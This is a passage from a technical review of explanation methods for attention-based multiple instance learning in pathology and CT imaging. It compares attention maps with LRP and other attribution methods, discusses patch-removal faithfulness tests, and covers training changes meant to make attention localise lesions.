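An earlier experiment by Hense and colleagues (2024) is consistent with this reading. They removed patches only from the top of the ranking, used only correctly classified slides, and tracked the probability of one target class. The table shows the average area under the curve, where lower is better. An area of 0.25 means that the prediction collapsed after roughly a quarter of the patches were removed.

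| Task | Model | Random | Attention | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | ABMIL | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | TransMIL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Lung subtypes | ABMIL | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| | TransMIL | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection | ABMIL | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| | TransMIL | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| TP53 mutation | ABMIL | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| | TransMIL | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Attention had a lower area than random order in all eight rows, although the differences for HPV were small. Hense and colleagues write that attention was not faithful outside tumour detection. That slightly understates how well it did on ABMIL's lung maps, where attention scored 0.70 and random order 0.98. LRP was much better than either, though, so a developer who shows only the attention map leaves out information the same model could provide.

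### How the better methods work

*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* introduced the "single" method in 2022. The method runs the model on each patch alone, as a bag of one, and uses the output as that patch's score. In ABMIL with a linear classifier, a lone patch gets an attention weight of 1, so its score is its value $v_k$ plus the constant $b$.

LRP starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the patches. The shares can be negative. Hense and colleagues adapted this older method to MIL in the xMIL paper. Their version treats the attention weights as fixed at the pooling step. For ABMIL with a linear classifier, this gives $a_k v_k$, the same as the contribution formula. LRP is more useful for transformers, where it can follow information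 that self-attention has moved from one patch to another.

Integrated gradients also existed before it was used in MIL. It scales all the embeddings up from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient of the output along the way. Multiplying this average by a patch's embedding gives the patch's score.

The best method depended mostly on the architecture. "Single" did best on ABMIL and MambaMIL, and LRP did best on the transformer. The success of "single" on ABMIL may be partly due to the test. With a linear classifier, ABMIL's score is a weighted average of the patch values, so removing the patch with the highest value can never raise the score, and removing the one with the lowest can never lower it. Ranking patches by value therefore moves the score in the desired direction at every step.

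This doesn't guarantee that the top patch in a "single" map affected the original prediction. Suppose a patch has a value of 10 but an attention weight of 0.0001, on a slide where the average value is 1. "Single" may rank the patch first, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.0009, and LRP would give it a contribution of only 0.001.

Faithful maps can also agree better with measured gene activity. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the total activity of a gene in small regions of breast cancer slides, then compared its patch scores with the gene's measured activity at each location. For the gene FASN, the three better methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. Attention's correlations were consistently lower for both genes tested. The experiment involved only four patients, and the genes were chosen partly because the model could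 learn to predict them.

In another experiment, the researchers grouped the HPV-positive slides by the kinds of cell in the tenth of each slide's patches with the highest LRP scores. In one group, the model relied heavily on immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from a tonsil. HPV-related tumours often grow there, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection, a possibility that an outline of the tumour could not have revealed.

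### Keeping or removing the most attended patches

A simpler test uses only one group of patches. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, call a set of patches $S$ sufficient if the model makes nearly the same prediction from $S$ alone, and necessary if the prediction changes noticeably without it:

$$|f(S) - f(X)| \le \delta_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad |f(X \setminus S) - f(X)| \ge \delta_n .$$

Here $X$ is the full bag, $f$ is the model's output, and the two thresholds are small numbers chosen in advance. The full bag is always sufficient and usually necessary, so the definitions are useful only with a limit on the size of $S$. Li and Su mostly used sets of about 5% of the patches.

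They tested nine MIL architectures on nine datasets. The table shows the average change in performance compared with the full bag. They describe attention's loss of 0.078 as Macro-F1, but only the four classification datasets use that measure. The other five are survival datasets scored by the C-index, which measures how well a model orders patients by risk.

| Patches chosen by | Keep only these | Remove these |
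|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Occlusion | −0.050 | −0.052 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

The most attended patches are far more informative than random ones, but the models perform worse with those patches alone than with the full bag. Removing the most attended patches barely lowers performance. Li and Su conclude from the last two results that attention fails as evidence of which patches drive a prediction.

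The comparison with occlusion suggests a more cautious reading. Occlusion scores patches by how the output changes without them, yet removing the patches it chose caused a drop of only 0.052. If the models can use evidence elsewhere on the slide, removing any small set of patches will have little effect, however faithful the ranking.

The measures also compare predictions with the true labels, so a removal that corrects a wrong prediction counts as an improvement, even though it shows that the patches affected the model. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the paper also reports a drop of 0.107 for removing the most attended patches, using a measure with the same definition as the one that gave 0.033.

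Li and Su's own method, GCE-MIL, changes the model by adding a gate between 0 and 1 to each patch. In ABMIL, the gate multiplies the patch's attention before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Training penalises the model if the average gate exceeds 0.05. It also favours higher gates for patches that match eight written descriptions, such as "gland formation" or "mitotic activity", according to a model trained on pathology images and text.

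The gates work together through a formula called noisy-OR. If $r_{im}$ is how well patch $i$ matches description $m$ and $\pi_i$ is its gate, the description's coverage is

$$v_m = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \pi_i r_{im}).$$

Two open gates with matches of 0.8 and 0.5 give a coverage of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and each further patch of the same kind adds less. For a new slide, GCE-MIL keeps the patches with gates above 0.5, then adds more patches until every description has a coverage of at least 0.95.

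High coverage doesn't prove that the slide contains the feature described. With the published settings, a patch whose embedding has zero similarity to a description still gets a match of 0.23, so twelve such patches are enough to cover the description.

The selected patches nevertheless passed both tests, with no loss when only they were kept and a loss of 0.176 when they were removed. On CAMELYON16, GCE-MIL also raised the overlap with outlined tumours (Dice) from 0.421 to 0.547 for ABMIL and from 0.103 to 0.398 for TransMIL. But these patches explain only the retrained model's predictions, so a hospital that already uses an ordinary ABMIL model would have to replace it to get these explanations.

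### Several sets of patches can each be enough

Suppose a slide has two tumour nests of 10 patches each and 80 normal patches. Tumour patches have a value of 5 and an exponentiated attention score of 10, and normal patches have a value of −1 and an exponentiated score of 1. An ABMIL model with a linear classifier and $b = 0$ then gives these predictions:

| Patches in the bag | Score | Probability of tumour |
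|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3.29 | 0.96 |
| Nest A only | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| All except nest A | 2.33 | 0.91 |
| All except both nests | −1.00 | 0.27 |

The results are the same with nest B in place of nest A. Each nest is sufficient by itself, but removing either one barely changes the prediction.

It is then unclear which patches drove the prediction. A test that keeps one nest at a time would identify both nests, while a test that removes one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Shapley values would divide the credit equally between them. None of these results is wrong, because each method measures something different about the same model.

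Li and Su looked for this kind of redundancy in BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides in seven diagnostic categories. They used a trained ABMIL model and counted a set of eight patches as sufficient if it kept the predicted class and lowered that class's probability by at most 0.05. They searched for sufficient sets with no patches in common and found at least two on 72.67% of the slides and at least three on 50.35%. When they built the sets from the most attended patches instead, 70.89% of slides had at least two.

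Random sets of eight were almost never sufficient, and only 0.38% of slides had two that were. The evidence on these slides is therefore limited to a minority of patches, but a subset of those patches is enough for the prediction. The random column in the 2024 experiment is consistent with this. Its areas of 0.84 to 1.00 mean that predictions usually held until most of the slide had been randomly removed, because a random sample still contains some of the informative patches.

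Two common arguments about attention maps are weaker when several regions support the same prediction. If removing the region with the highest attention does not change the prediction, the model may still have used that region along with a similar one. If two equally accurate models highlight different regions, both maps may be faithful. However, a map that highlights only one of two tumour nests would be a poor substitute for expert labels, even if that nest is enough for the prediction.

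### Problems with the removal test

Removing a patch from an ABMIL bag redistributes its attention weight among the remaining patches, so each removal measures how the patch compares with those that remain. If every patch carries the same evidence, as with the scanner that leaves a ring pattern on every slice, the prediction curve stays flat until the bag is empty. Every ranking then has a gain of zero, and the test cannot show that the model depends on the ring.

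If a model uses the order or position of patches, removing some may also change how it treats the rest. Near the end of each curve, the bags are tiny and contain only one kind of tissue. The training data may have included no bags like these, but these steps count as much as the first ones.

When the tumour is small, an imprecise map can also have a high gain in patch flipping. Suppose a tumour fills 1% of a slide and the model outputs 1 if any of it is present and 0 otherwise. A map that ranks the tumour patches first has a gain of about 0.99, and one that scatters them through its top 5% still has a gain of about 0.95, even though four fifths of the patches in that top 5% are normal tissue. A high gain therefore does not mean that a pathologist could use the map to outline the tumour.

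Interactions between patches are harder to handle. "Single" scores each patch alone, so it may miss two findings that the model needs together. Hense and colleagues tested this with bags of handwritten digits that were positive if they contained two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4. A 2 supports a positive label only if the bag also contains a 1 or a 3, but "single" gives it the same score in every bag. They measured how well each method separated supporting, irrelevant and refuting digits, with 1 as a perfect score. On TransMIL, LRP scored 0.81, "single" 0.77, attention 0.60 and random scores 0.54.

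The problem can be much worse on real slides. Hense and colleagues describe a head and neck tumour for which TransMIL's predicted probability of HPV was close to 0. When they ran each patch through the model alone, every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for HPV. A map of those scores would show the whole slide as evidence for HPV, contrary to the model's prediction for the slide.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge that LRP and patch flipping both assign effects to individual patches, so neither can explicitly show that two patches mattered as a pair.

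### Removing parts of a 3D scan

Slices can be left out of a bag just as patches can, but testing a map that highlights regions inside each slice brings back the problem of painting over an image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined this problem with breast MRI. The model processed each slice with a vision transformer, combined the slices with a second transformer, and classified the breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was only moderately accurate, with 57% of its 116 test predictions correct.

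They removed regions by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the image, or blocking the transformer from attending to them. The last method, attention masking, is closest to leaving an instance out of a bag. The table shows the area under the confidence curve when they removed the most important regions first, so a smaller area is better.

| Ranking | Painted black | Attention masking |
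|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

The best methods looked hardly better than random with black paint, but they were clearly better than random with attention masking. With black paint, all the areas were close to one third, the chance level for three classes, so the paint itself probably ruined the predictions. The choice of paint also changed which method ranked first. A study that tested only black paint could have wrongly concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

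Poolpol and colleagues also found that comparisons with attention are often uneven, because Grad-CAM and similar methods produce a separate map for each class, while attention produces one map for all classes. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the classes raised its area from 0.336 to 0.475 (lower is better). Attention from the last layer, weighted by the attention each slice received, had an area of 0.407. This was better than random and about as good as the best class-averaged method, but worse than class-specific Grad-CAM.

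This result supports the idea that attention scores badly in the 60-setting benchmark partly because it lacks a direction. But it comes from one small dataset and one model, and averaging is only one way to remove class information. The experiment also removed regions within slices, so it does not show how faithful the weights of entire slices are. Removing one slice at a time from a CT scan would raise the redundancy problem again, because a typical head bleed covers 12 consecutive slices and the remaining 11 would still show it.

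### Is an attended patch different from normal tissue?

Some patch always receives the most attention, even on a healthy slide. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) develops a significance test for whether a highly attended patch differs from normal tissue. The test finds the patches most similar to the attended patch in a reference set of normal slides, chooses the most central of these, and measures the distance between the two.

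An ordinary p-value would be invalid because the same data are used to select the patches and to test them. If a model picks the most unusual of thousands of normal patches, that patch will look abnormal by chance. Selective inference corrects for this by calculating how large the distance would typically be among datasets that led to the same selections. In a simulation where only about 1 in 10,000 normal instances received enough attention to be tested, the ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test kept their rate close to the intended 5%.

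Hashimoto and colleagues then applied the test to an ABMIL model on CAMELYON16, using slides from one hospital and only large metastases. They tested patches whose pre-softmax attention score exceeded a threshold set on separate normal slides. In nine tumour slides, 57.0% of the 1,962 tested patches differed significantly from normal tissue, compared with 3.7% of 297 in 30 normal slides. The remaining 43% in the tumour slides may be normal tissue that received high attention, or tumour that the test was too weak to detect.

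The test could help a pathologist decide which bright patches to take seriously. But it relies on a simple model of the noise in the embeddings, and an unusual piece of healthy tissue could also be significant.

It does not measure faithfulness, because it never uses the classifier or removes a patch from the bag. In the version of ABMIL that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, a sigmoid maps each attention score to between 0 and 1 before the softmax, so no patch can have more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of any other. On a slide with hundreds of patches, a patch could be highly attended and significantly abnormal and still have almost no effect on the prediction.

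## Training changes meant to make attention localise

Researchers have proposed many ways of training attention models so that the highest weights fall on the diseased instances. Each method also tests a possible reason why ordinary attention often fails to do this. For example, if adding information about neighbouring slices improves the attention map, the lack of that information was probably part of the problem. But most of these studies compared the new maps only with expert labels, so they show little about whether the highly weighted instances drive the model's prediction.

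| Change to training | What it adds | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Information from neighbouring instances | Label agreement |
| Probabilistic smoothing | The same, plus an uncertainty for each weight | Bag accuracy, with a few example maps |
| Normal Guidance | A preference for bell-shaped attention | Label agreement |
| Anchor model | Attention that changes slowly during training | Label agreement |
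| Counterfactual training | A second map, for opposing evidence | Label agreement and faithfulness |
| Pseudo-labels | A training target for every instance | Label agreement of the instance predictions |
| Anatomical cropping | Removal of slices far from the organ | Bag accuracy and the share of tumour slices kept |

### Smoothing

SmAP's smoothing step replaces the embeddings $h_i$ of a bag with new embeddings $g_i$ that minimise

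$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2 \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_i \lVert h_i - g_i\rVert^2 .$$

$A_{ij}$ is positive if instances $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and zero otherwise. The first term, the Dirichlet energy, is large when neighbours differ, and the second is large when the new embeddings are far from the originals. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Castro-Macías and colleagues start it at 0.5 and learn it during training.

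Suppose one number in the embeddings of three consecutive slices is (0, 4, 0). With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $A_{ij} = 1$ for neighbours, the minimum is at (1, 2, 1), so the middle slice loses half its value to its neighbours. If four slices have the values (0, 4, 4, 0), the result is (1.33, 2.67, 2.67, 1.33), and the two high slices keep two thirds of their value. Smoothing therefore favours runs of similar slices over isolated ones. This helps when an isolated high value is noise, but it weakens the signal from a lesion visible in only one slice.

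The exact solution requires inverting a matrix with a row for every instance, which takes too much computation for a pathology slide. Castro-Macías and colleagues approximate it with ten rounds of mixing each embedding with its neighbours and its original value. They also tried smoothing the attention scores instead of the embeddings, with similar results. Smoothing the scores makes the map easier to interpret, because each weight still applies to the embedding of a single instance.

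In the CT experiments of Harvey and colleagues, smoothing raised ABMIL's localisation AUROC by 0.095 on head scans, 0.130 on chest scans and 0.038 on abdominal scans. Missing context was therefore probably part of ABMIL's problem, but not all of it, since the smoothed model still scored below the centred Gaussian on all three scan types. Smoothing also raised TransMIL's score by 0.031 on head scans and 0.069 on chest scans, although TransMIL can already combine information from different slices, so access to neighbouring slices apparently doesn't ensure that a model learns to use them well.

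*Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) applies the same idea to the attention scores and adds uncertainty. For each instance, the network outputs a mean $m_i$ and a variance $s_i$ instead of one score. To make a prediction, the model draws several sets of scores from these distributions, pools the bag with each set and averages the resulting probabilities. Training adds a penalty for departing from a prior under which smooth attention is more likely. Apart from a constant, the penalty is

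$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(m_i - m_j)^2 + \sum_i \left(d_i s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\log s_i\right), \qquad d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}.$$

The first part of the penalty is the same Dirichlet energy, computed on the mean scores. Fixing the variances at zero and dropping the second part gives the penalty that Wu and colleagues used on head CT in 2023.

The second part affects how to read the uncertainty map. Taken alone, this part is smallest when $s_i = 1/(2d_i)$, so an instance with weak links to its neighbours gets a high variance. In this method, links weaken as embeddings differ more. A patch might therefore look uncertain because it differs from the surrounding tissue, as patches at a tumour's edge do, rather than because the model has made a mistake there.

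The change raised ABMIL's scan-level AUROC from 0.879 to 0.902 on 1,150 head scans. With a transformer, it made no clear difference (0.911 before and 0.908 after).

### Normal Guidance

Harvey and colleagues developed Normal Guidance after finding that a fixed bell curve localised better than learned attention. They wanted to keep the bell shape but let the model set its position and width.

During training, the method treats the attention weights of a scan as a probability distribution over slice positions and calculates its mean and variance:

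$$\mu = \sum_j j\,a_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_j j^2 a_j - \mu^2 .$$

It then draws a normal curve with this mean and variance over the slices and rescales it to sum to one, which gives the reference $r$. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a penalty for the divergence between $r$ and the attention weights $a$. In the main experiments, the penalty is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j r_j \log(r_j/a_j)$. The method recalculates the reference at every step but treats it as fixed when computing the gradient, so the attention moves towards the curve.

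For example, suppose five slices have attention weights of 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. Their attention-weighted mean position is 2.9 and the variance is 1.49. The gradient of the penalty with respect to each slice's score before the softmax is $a_j - r_j$, so gradient descent raises the scores of slices whose weights are below the curve and lowers the scores of those whose weights are above it. With a step size of 1 and no classification loss, the weights change as follows.

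| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention before | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bell curve | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Attention after | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The update lowers the two attention peaks, at slices 2 and 4, and starts to raise attention on slice 3 between them. This corrects a mistake if all three slices show blood, because the model had given too little attention to slice 3, but it moves attention onto a healthy slice if only slices 2 and 4 show blood.

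For TransMIL, Harvey and colleagues use a multi-head version. Each of the eight attention heads in the last layer gets its own bell curve, so the averaged map can have several peaks. The table shows the localisation AUROC of both versions.

| Attention map | Head CT | Chest CT | Abdominal CT | Shifted Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred Gaussian | 0.850 ± 0.001 | 0.780 ± 0.002 | 0.573 ± 0.031 | 0.689 ± 0.015 |
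| ABMIL with Normal Guidance | 0.871 ± 0.002 | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.663 ± 0.006 | 0.541 ± 0.055 |
| TransMIL with multi-head version | 0.869 ± 0.002 | 0.869 ± 0.002 | 0.634 ± 0.007 | 0.706 ± 0.076 |
| Ceiling | 0.896 ± 0.003 | 0.871 ± 0.004 | 0.717 ± 0.011 | 0.884 ± 0.004 |

Guidance produced a large improvement on real scans. Without it, ABMIL scored 0.736 on head CT, 0.558 on chest CT and 0.526 on abdominal CT. With it, ABMIL covered 94% of the distance from chance to the ceiling on head scans, 99% on chest scans and 75% on abdominal scans. Results also varied much less between data splits, with the standard deviation on chest CT falling from 0.086 to 0.005.

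With the penalty, ABMIL's scan-level AUROC rose by between 0.006 and 0.014, less than the standard deviations. The penalty therefore mostly selected among attention maps that fit the scan labels about equally well.

Harvey and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring divergence on head CT:

| Divergence | Localisation AUROC | Scan AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.871 | 0.925 |
| Reverse KL | 0.869 | 0.919 |
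| Squared error | 0.834 | 0.924 |

Forward KL penalises low attention where the curve is high, and reverse KL penalises high attention where the curve is low, but the two localised equally well. Squared error did worse, but the comparison used the same penalty strength for all three, and squared error is a much weaker penalty on long scans. If a scan has ten times as many slices, each with a tenth of the weight, the KL divergence stays about the same while the sum of squared errors falls to a tenth. A stronger squared-error penalty might have localised as well as the KL penalties.

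### Does the guidance find lesions or the middle of the body?

The penalty contains no information about what a lesion looks like. A bell curve over slice 10 satisfies it about as well as one over slice 25, so anything specific to the patient has to come from the classification loss. How much of the improvement comes from that loss is an open question.

A new ABMIL model gives nearly equal attention to all 40 slices of a 40-slice scan, so the mean position is 20.5 and the standard deviation is 11.5. The reference curve therefore peaks in the middle of the scan, at about 0.038, and falls to 0.009 at the ends. Repeated updates would turn the flat weights into a bell over the middle, even if the model learned nothing about bleeding. That map would be a wider version of the centred Gaussian, and width doesn't affect AUROC. The guidance alone could therefore plausibly bring a model close to the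 baseline's AUROC of 0.850 on head CT.

The failure on Shifted Mean MIL supports this explanation. ABMIL computes each attention score from one slice's embedding, and the embeddings in these synthetic bags contain no information about position, so no setting of its parameters could produce a bell curve over positions. Guidance barely changed its result (0.541, compared with 0.546 without it). Guidance worked on real CT scans, where embeddings reveal position because slices at the ends of a scan are darker. TransMIL has a step that encodes position, and its multi-head version averaged 0.706 on the synthetic data, with a standard deviation of 0.076. That is not clearly better than the centred Gaussian's 0.689.

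On real scans, guided attention beats the centred Gaussian by 0.021 on head CT, 0.086 on chest CT and 0.090 on abdominal CT. Harvey and colleagues find it reassuring that attention learned from image features can outperform a rule that ignores the image, but the useful features might be anatomical rather than signs of disease. Chest scans vary in how much of the neck and abdomen they include, so the middle slice shows a different part of the body in different patients. A model that always attended to the level of the main lung arteries would beat a Gaussian fixed to the middle slice without detecting clots.

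A better baseline would locate each slice in the body and weight it by how often lesions occur at that level. Guided attention would have to beat this baseline to show that it responds to the individual patient's lesion. Another check would be to compare where the bell falls in healthy scans and in scans with a clot. If the position is the same, it mostly reflects anatomy.

A single bell-shaped reference curve fits scattered lesions poorly. Suppose a chest scan has one clot around slice 60 and another around slice 180, and the model divides its attention equally between them. The mean position is 120, where there is no clot, and the standard deviation is 60. The reference curve is highest at slice 120 and only 61% as high at the two clots. The model can reduce the penalty by spreading attention over the healthy slices in between or by no longer attending to one of the clots.

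The multi-head version should handle this better, and 35% of the positive chest scans have more than one run of positive slices. But it scored only 0.003 higher than the single bell on chest CT. Harvey and colleagues did not score the scans with several runs separately, so the benefit on those scans could be larger than the average difference. For a disease that affects most of the brain, neither version has an obvious target.

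Normal Guidance also applies its penalty to healthy scans. In the head CT study by Saab and colleagues, attention was nearly flat when the model predicted no bleeding and concentrated when it predicted bleeding. The penalty would tend to remove this useful difference by putting a peak in healthy scans too. Harvey and colleagues suggest testing a different reference for negative scans, such as a uniform one.

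### Attention that keeps changing during training

Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, investigated whether attention stabilises during training. After each epoch, they compared a slide's attention weights with those from the previous epoch using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The weights kept oscillating in four attention models on two pathology datasets. TransMIL's attention map of one tumour slide never converged and highlighted only part of the cancer.

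Their paper suggests this can happen because, in most bags, different attention weights can produce the same pooled embedding, and therefore the same score, even with a non-linear classifier. This is possible when the instance embeddings in a bag are affinely dependent, as Ye and colleagues found in 99.2% of bags in CAMELYON16 and 96.1% in BRACS. The embeddings are always affinely dependent when a slide has at least two more patches than each embedding has dimensions.

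Ye and colleagues' remedy is to train the model alongside a slowly changing copy of its attention module, called the anchor. After each training step, the anchor's parameters $\theta'$ move slightly towards the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta' + (1-m)\,\theta ,$$

where $m$ is a number between 0 and 1. A KL penalty then pulls the model's attention towards the anchor's. The gradient has the same form as in Normal Guidance, but the target is the model's own recent attention instead of a bell curve. Once training ends, the anchor is no longer needed.

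The anchor also replaces the softmax with a normalised sigmoid, which divides the sigmoid of each patch's score, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, by the sum over all patches. The sigmoid levels off as scores rise, so several patches with high scores can receive similar weights. For example, if three tumour patches score 2, 4 and 6 and a normal patch scores −4, the softmax gives the tumour patches weights of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The normalised sigmoid gives them 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, and gives the normal patch 0.006.

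Ye and colleagues prove that the normalised sigmoid keeps the weight of each low-scoring patch small, but the combined weight of these patches can still be large. If there were 8,000 normal patches scoring −4 instead of just one, the three tumour patches together would get about 2% of the attention under the sigmoid and 76% under the softmax. The tumour patches would still rank highest on the sigmoid's attention map, but the anchor would pull the model towards a pooled embedding that comes almost entirely from normal tissue.

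On CAMELYON16, ASMIL's maps had a Dice overlap with the outlined tumours of 0.586, compared with 0.525 for DTFD-MIL and 0.103 for TransMIL. This comparison does not isolate the effect of stability, because ASMIL also differs from the other models in architecture. It uses a small set of learned tokens to collect information from the patches and a second transformer to combine the tokens. The localisation table includes neither ABMIL nor a version of ASMIL without the anchor.

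For CLAM, DTFD-MIL, DSMIL and TransMIL, the Dice scores in Ye and colleagues' comparison table match those in Li and Su's *Spatial Blindness* to three decimal places, so the two tables are probably not independent. But TransMIL's FROC is 0.087 in Ye and colleagues' table and 0.487 in Li and Su's. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the finding that TransMIL's brightest patches often fall inside a tumour is doubtful.

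The evidence that the anchor improves classification is better, because Ye and colleagues added it to existing models and changed nothing else. On BRACS, it raised ABMIL's F1 from 0.680 to 0.751, and the normalised sigmoid then added only 0.002. Instability may therefore hinder training. But a stable attention map can still be wrong, and attention that stabilises in one training run might settle on different instances in the next. Unlike the anchor, averaging the attention of many models addresses these differences between runs.

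### Training a second map for opposing evidence

CAR-MIL, from Chraki and colleagues (2026), adds a second attention network to ABMIL. The two networks share the same embeddings and classifier. The first, called factual, produces the prediction. The second, called counterfactual, is trained to give the correct class a lower score than the factual network does, while a penalty limits how far its attention scores can move from the factual ones. The difference between the two networks' attention scores should show which instances the prediction depends on.

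With a linear classifier, the algebra supports this. Chraki and colleagues show that a small change in the attention score of instance $j$ changes the class score in proportion to $a_j(v_j - \bar v)$, the same quantity that governs ABMIL's training. In the earlier bag with values (4, −1, 0) and attention weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), this is 0.74 for slice 1, −0.65 for slice 2 and −0.09 for slice 3. Reducing the attention score of slice 1 therefore lowers the class score fastest, followed by increasing that of slice 2. The change in attention identifies slice 1 as supporting the class and slice 2 as opposing it, whereas the ordinary attention map ranked slice 2 first and slice 1 last.

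Chraki and colleagues tested the method on two of the earlier digit tasks. In Four Bags, the model detects 8s and 9s, and in Adjacent Pairs, it detects two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The first score is an AUPRC for how well a map finds the digits that support the label. The two-sided score averages this with an AUPRC for finding the digits that oppose the label. All scores are out of 100.

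| Method | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, two-sided | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| ABMIL, attention | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| ABMIL, "single" scores | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| CAR-MIL, both maps | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

On Four Bags, counterfactual training did not improve the map of supporting digits. The whole gain was in identifying opposing digits, where the two averages imply a score of 19.4 for ABMIL and 92.6 for CAR-MIL. ABMIL's score is lower than a random ranking would get. To find opposing digits, Chraki and colleagues reversed ABMIL's attention ranking, so that the least attended digits counted as the strongest opposition. But a digit that counts against a class matters to the prediction and may well attract attention, which would put it at the bottom of the reversed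 ranking. Unlike ABMIL's map, CAR-MIL's has a sign that distinguishes supporting digits from opposing ones.

The "single" method also scored 87.7 on the two-sided measure for Four Bags, using an unmodified ABMIL model without retraining. CAR-MIL's advantage is clearer on Adjacent Pairs, where a digit's role depends on what else is in the bag. CAR-MIL also classified those bags better than ABMIL, with an AUC of 94.1 against 85.7, so its advantage there may come partly from being a more accurate model.

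On CAMELYON16 with the UNI encoder, ABMIL's attention already had an AUPRC of 93.2 for tumour patches, which left little room for improvement. CAR-MIL scored 94.8 with one measure of distance between the two maps and 91.7 with the other, so the effect is small, and whether it is a gain or a loss depends on the distance measure. Adding the method to TransMIL raised its AUPRC from 28.2 to 32.6, which is still poor.

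Chraki and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing patches from correctly classified breast cancer slides, starting with those ranked most important. CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly, while ABMIL's changed irregularly. This is encouraging, but the two models differed in how their patches were ranked as well as in training. CAR-MIL's patches were ranked by the signed difference between its two maps, and ABMIL's by attention, which has no sign. Ranking ABMIL's patches by contribution or by "single" scores would show whether the training made the model easier to explain or whether the better ranking accounts for the result.

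The two maps are also less similar than the method is designed to make them. On BRACS, one version's factual and counterfactual attention had a correlation of −0.67, so the counterfactual map tended to be high where the factual map was low. In the other version, the correlation averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The counterfactual map therefore may not show the smallest change that would weaken the prediction.

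### Instance labels and outside guides

The most direct way to make attention match expert labels is to train it on them. Harvey and colleagues describe how to do this within the framework of Normal Guidance. The reference for a positive scan spreads attention equally over the slices that experts marked, and the reference for a negative scan spreads it equally over all slices. A model that reproduced these references on new scans would have a perfect localisation AUROC. Harvey and colleagues did not test the idea on CT, but they cite earlier work that used instance labels to supervise attention in heart ultrasound and pathology.

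Supervising attention would prevent some shortcuts but not others. A model would rely less on a surgical drain near the top of the head, because the slices there would get little attention. It could still rely on a scanner's ring pattern, which the classifier can detect just as well in the slices that show bleeding.

Baručić and Kybic, in *Multiple Instance Learning*, use the attention weights as provisional instance labels, so they don't need expert labels. They apply ABMIL's bag classifier to each instance as well as to the bag. In a negative bag, the target for every instance is 0. In a positive bag, the target is the instance's attention weight divided by the largest weight in the bag. Because early attention is unreliable, the weight of the instance loss starts at 0.001 and doubles every epoch until it reaches 1.

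The table compares the method with ordinary ABMIL and with a model trained on every instance label. The scores are instance AUROCs out of 100, with standard errors over five runs. They appear to be computed from the classifier's output for each instance, not from the attention weights.

| Training | MNIST digits | CAMELYON16 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 96.2 ± 0.9 | 88.8 ± 2.4 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
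| With pseudo-labels | 97.7 ± 0.2 | 92.3 ± 1.2 | 77.4 ± 0.4 |
| With all instance labels | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 94.7 ± 1.0 | 82.6 ± 0.3 |

On CAMELYON16, full patch labels gained only 2.4 points over the pseudo-labels, a small gain for the effort of outlining every tumour. In the faces task, where a bag is a group photograph and a positive instance is a person under twenty, full labels gained 5.2 points, so the value of labels depends on the task.

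In another experiment, they removed negative instances from the positive bags, so that key instances made up a growing share of each bag. With ordinary training, ABMIL's bag predictions improved, but its instance predictions got worse. If most of the bag is positive, a model can classify the bag correctly without learning to separate the instances. With pseudo-labels, the instance predictions stayed accurate.

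This kind of training could plausibly also make attention more faithful. The instance loss raises the values of heavily attended instances in positive bags, which should bring the ranking by attention closer to the ranking by contribution. Baručić and Kybic did not check this with a removal test.

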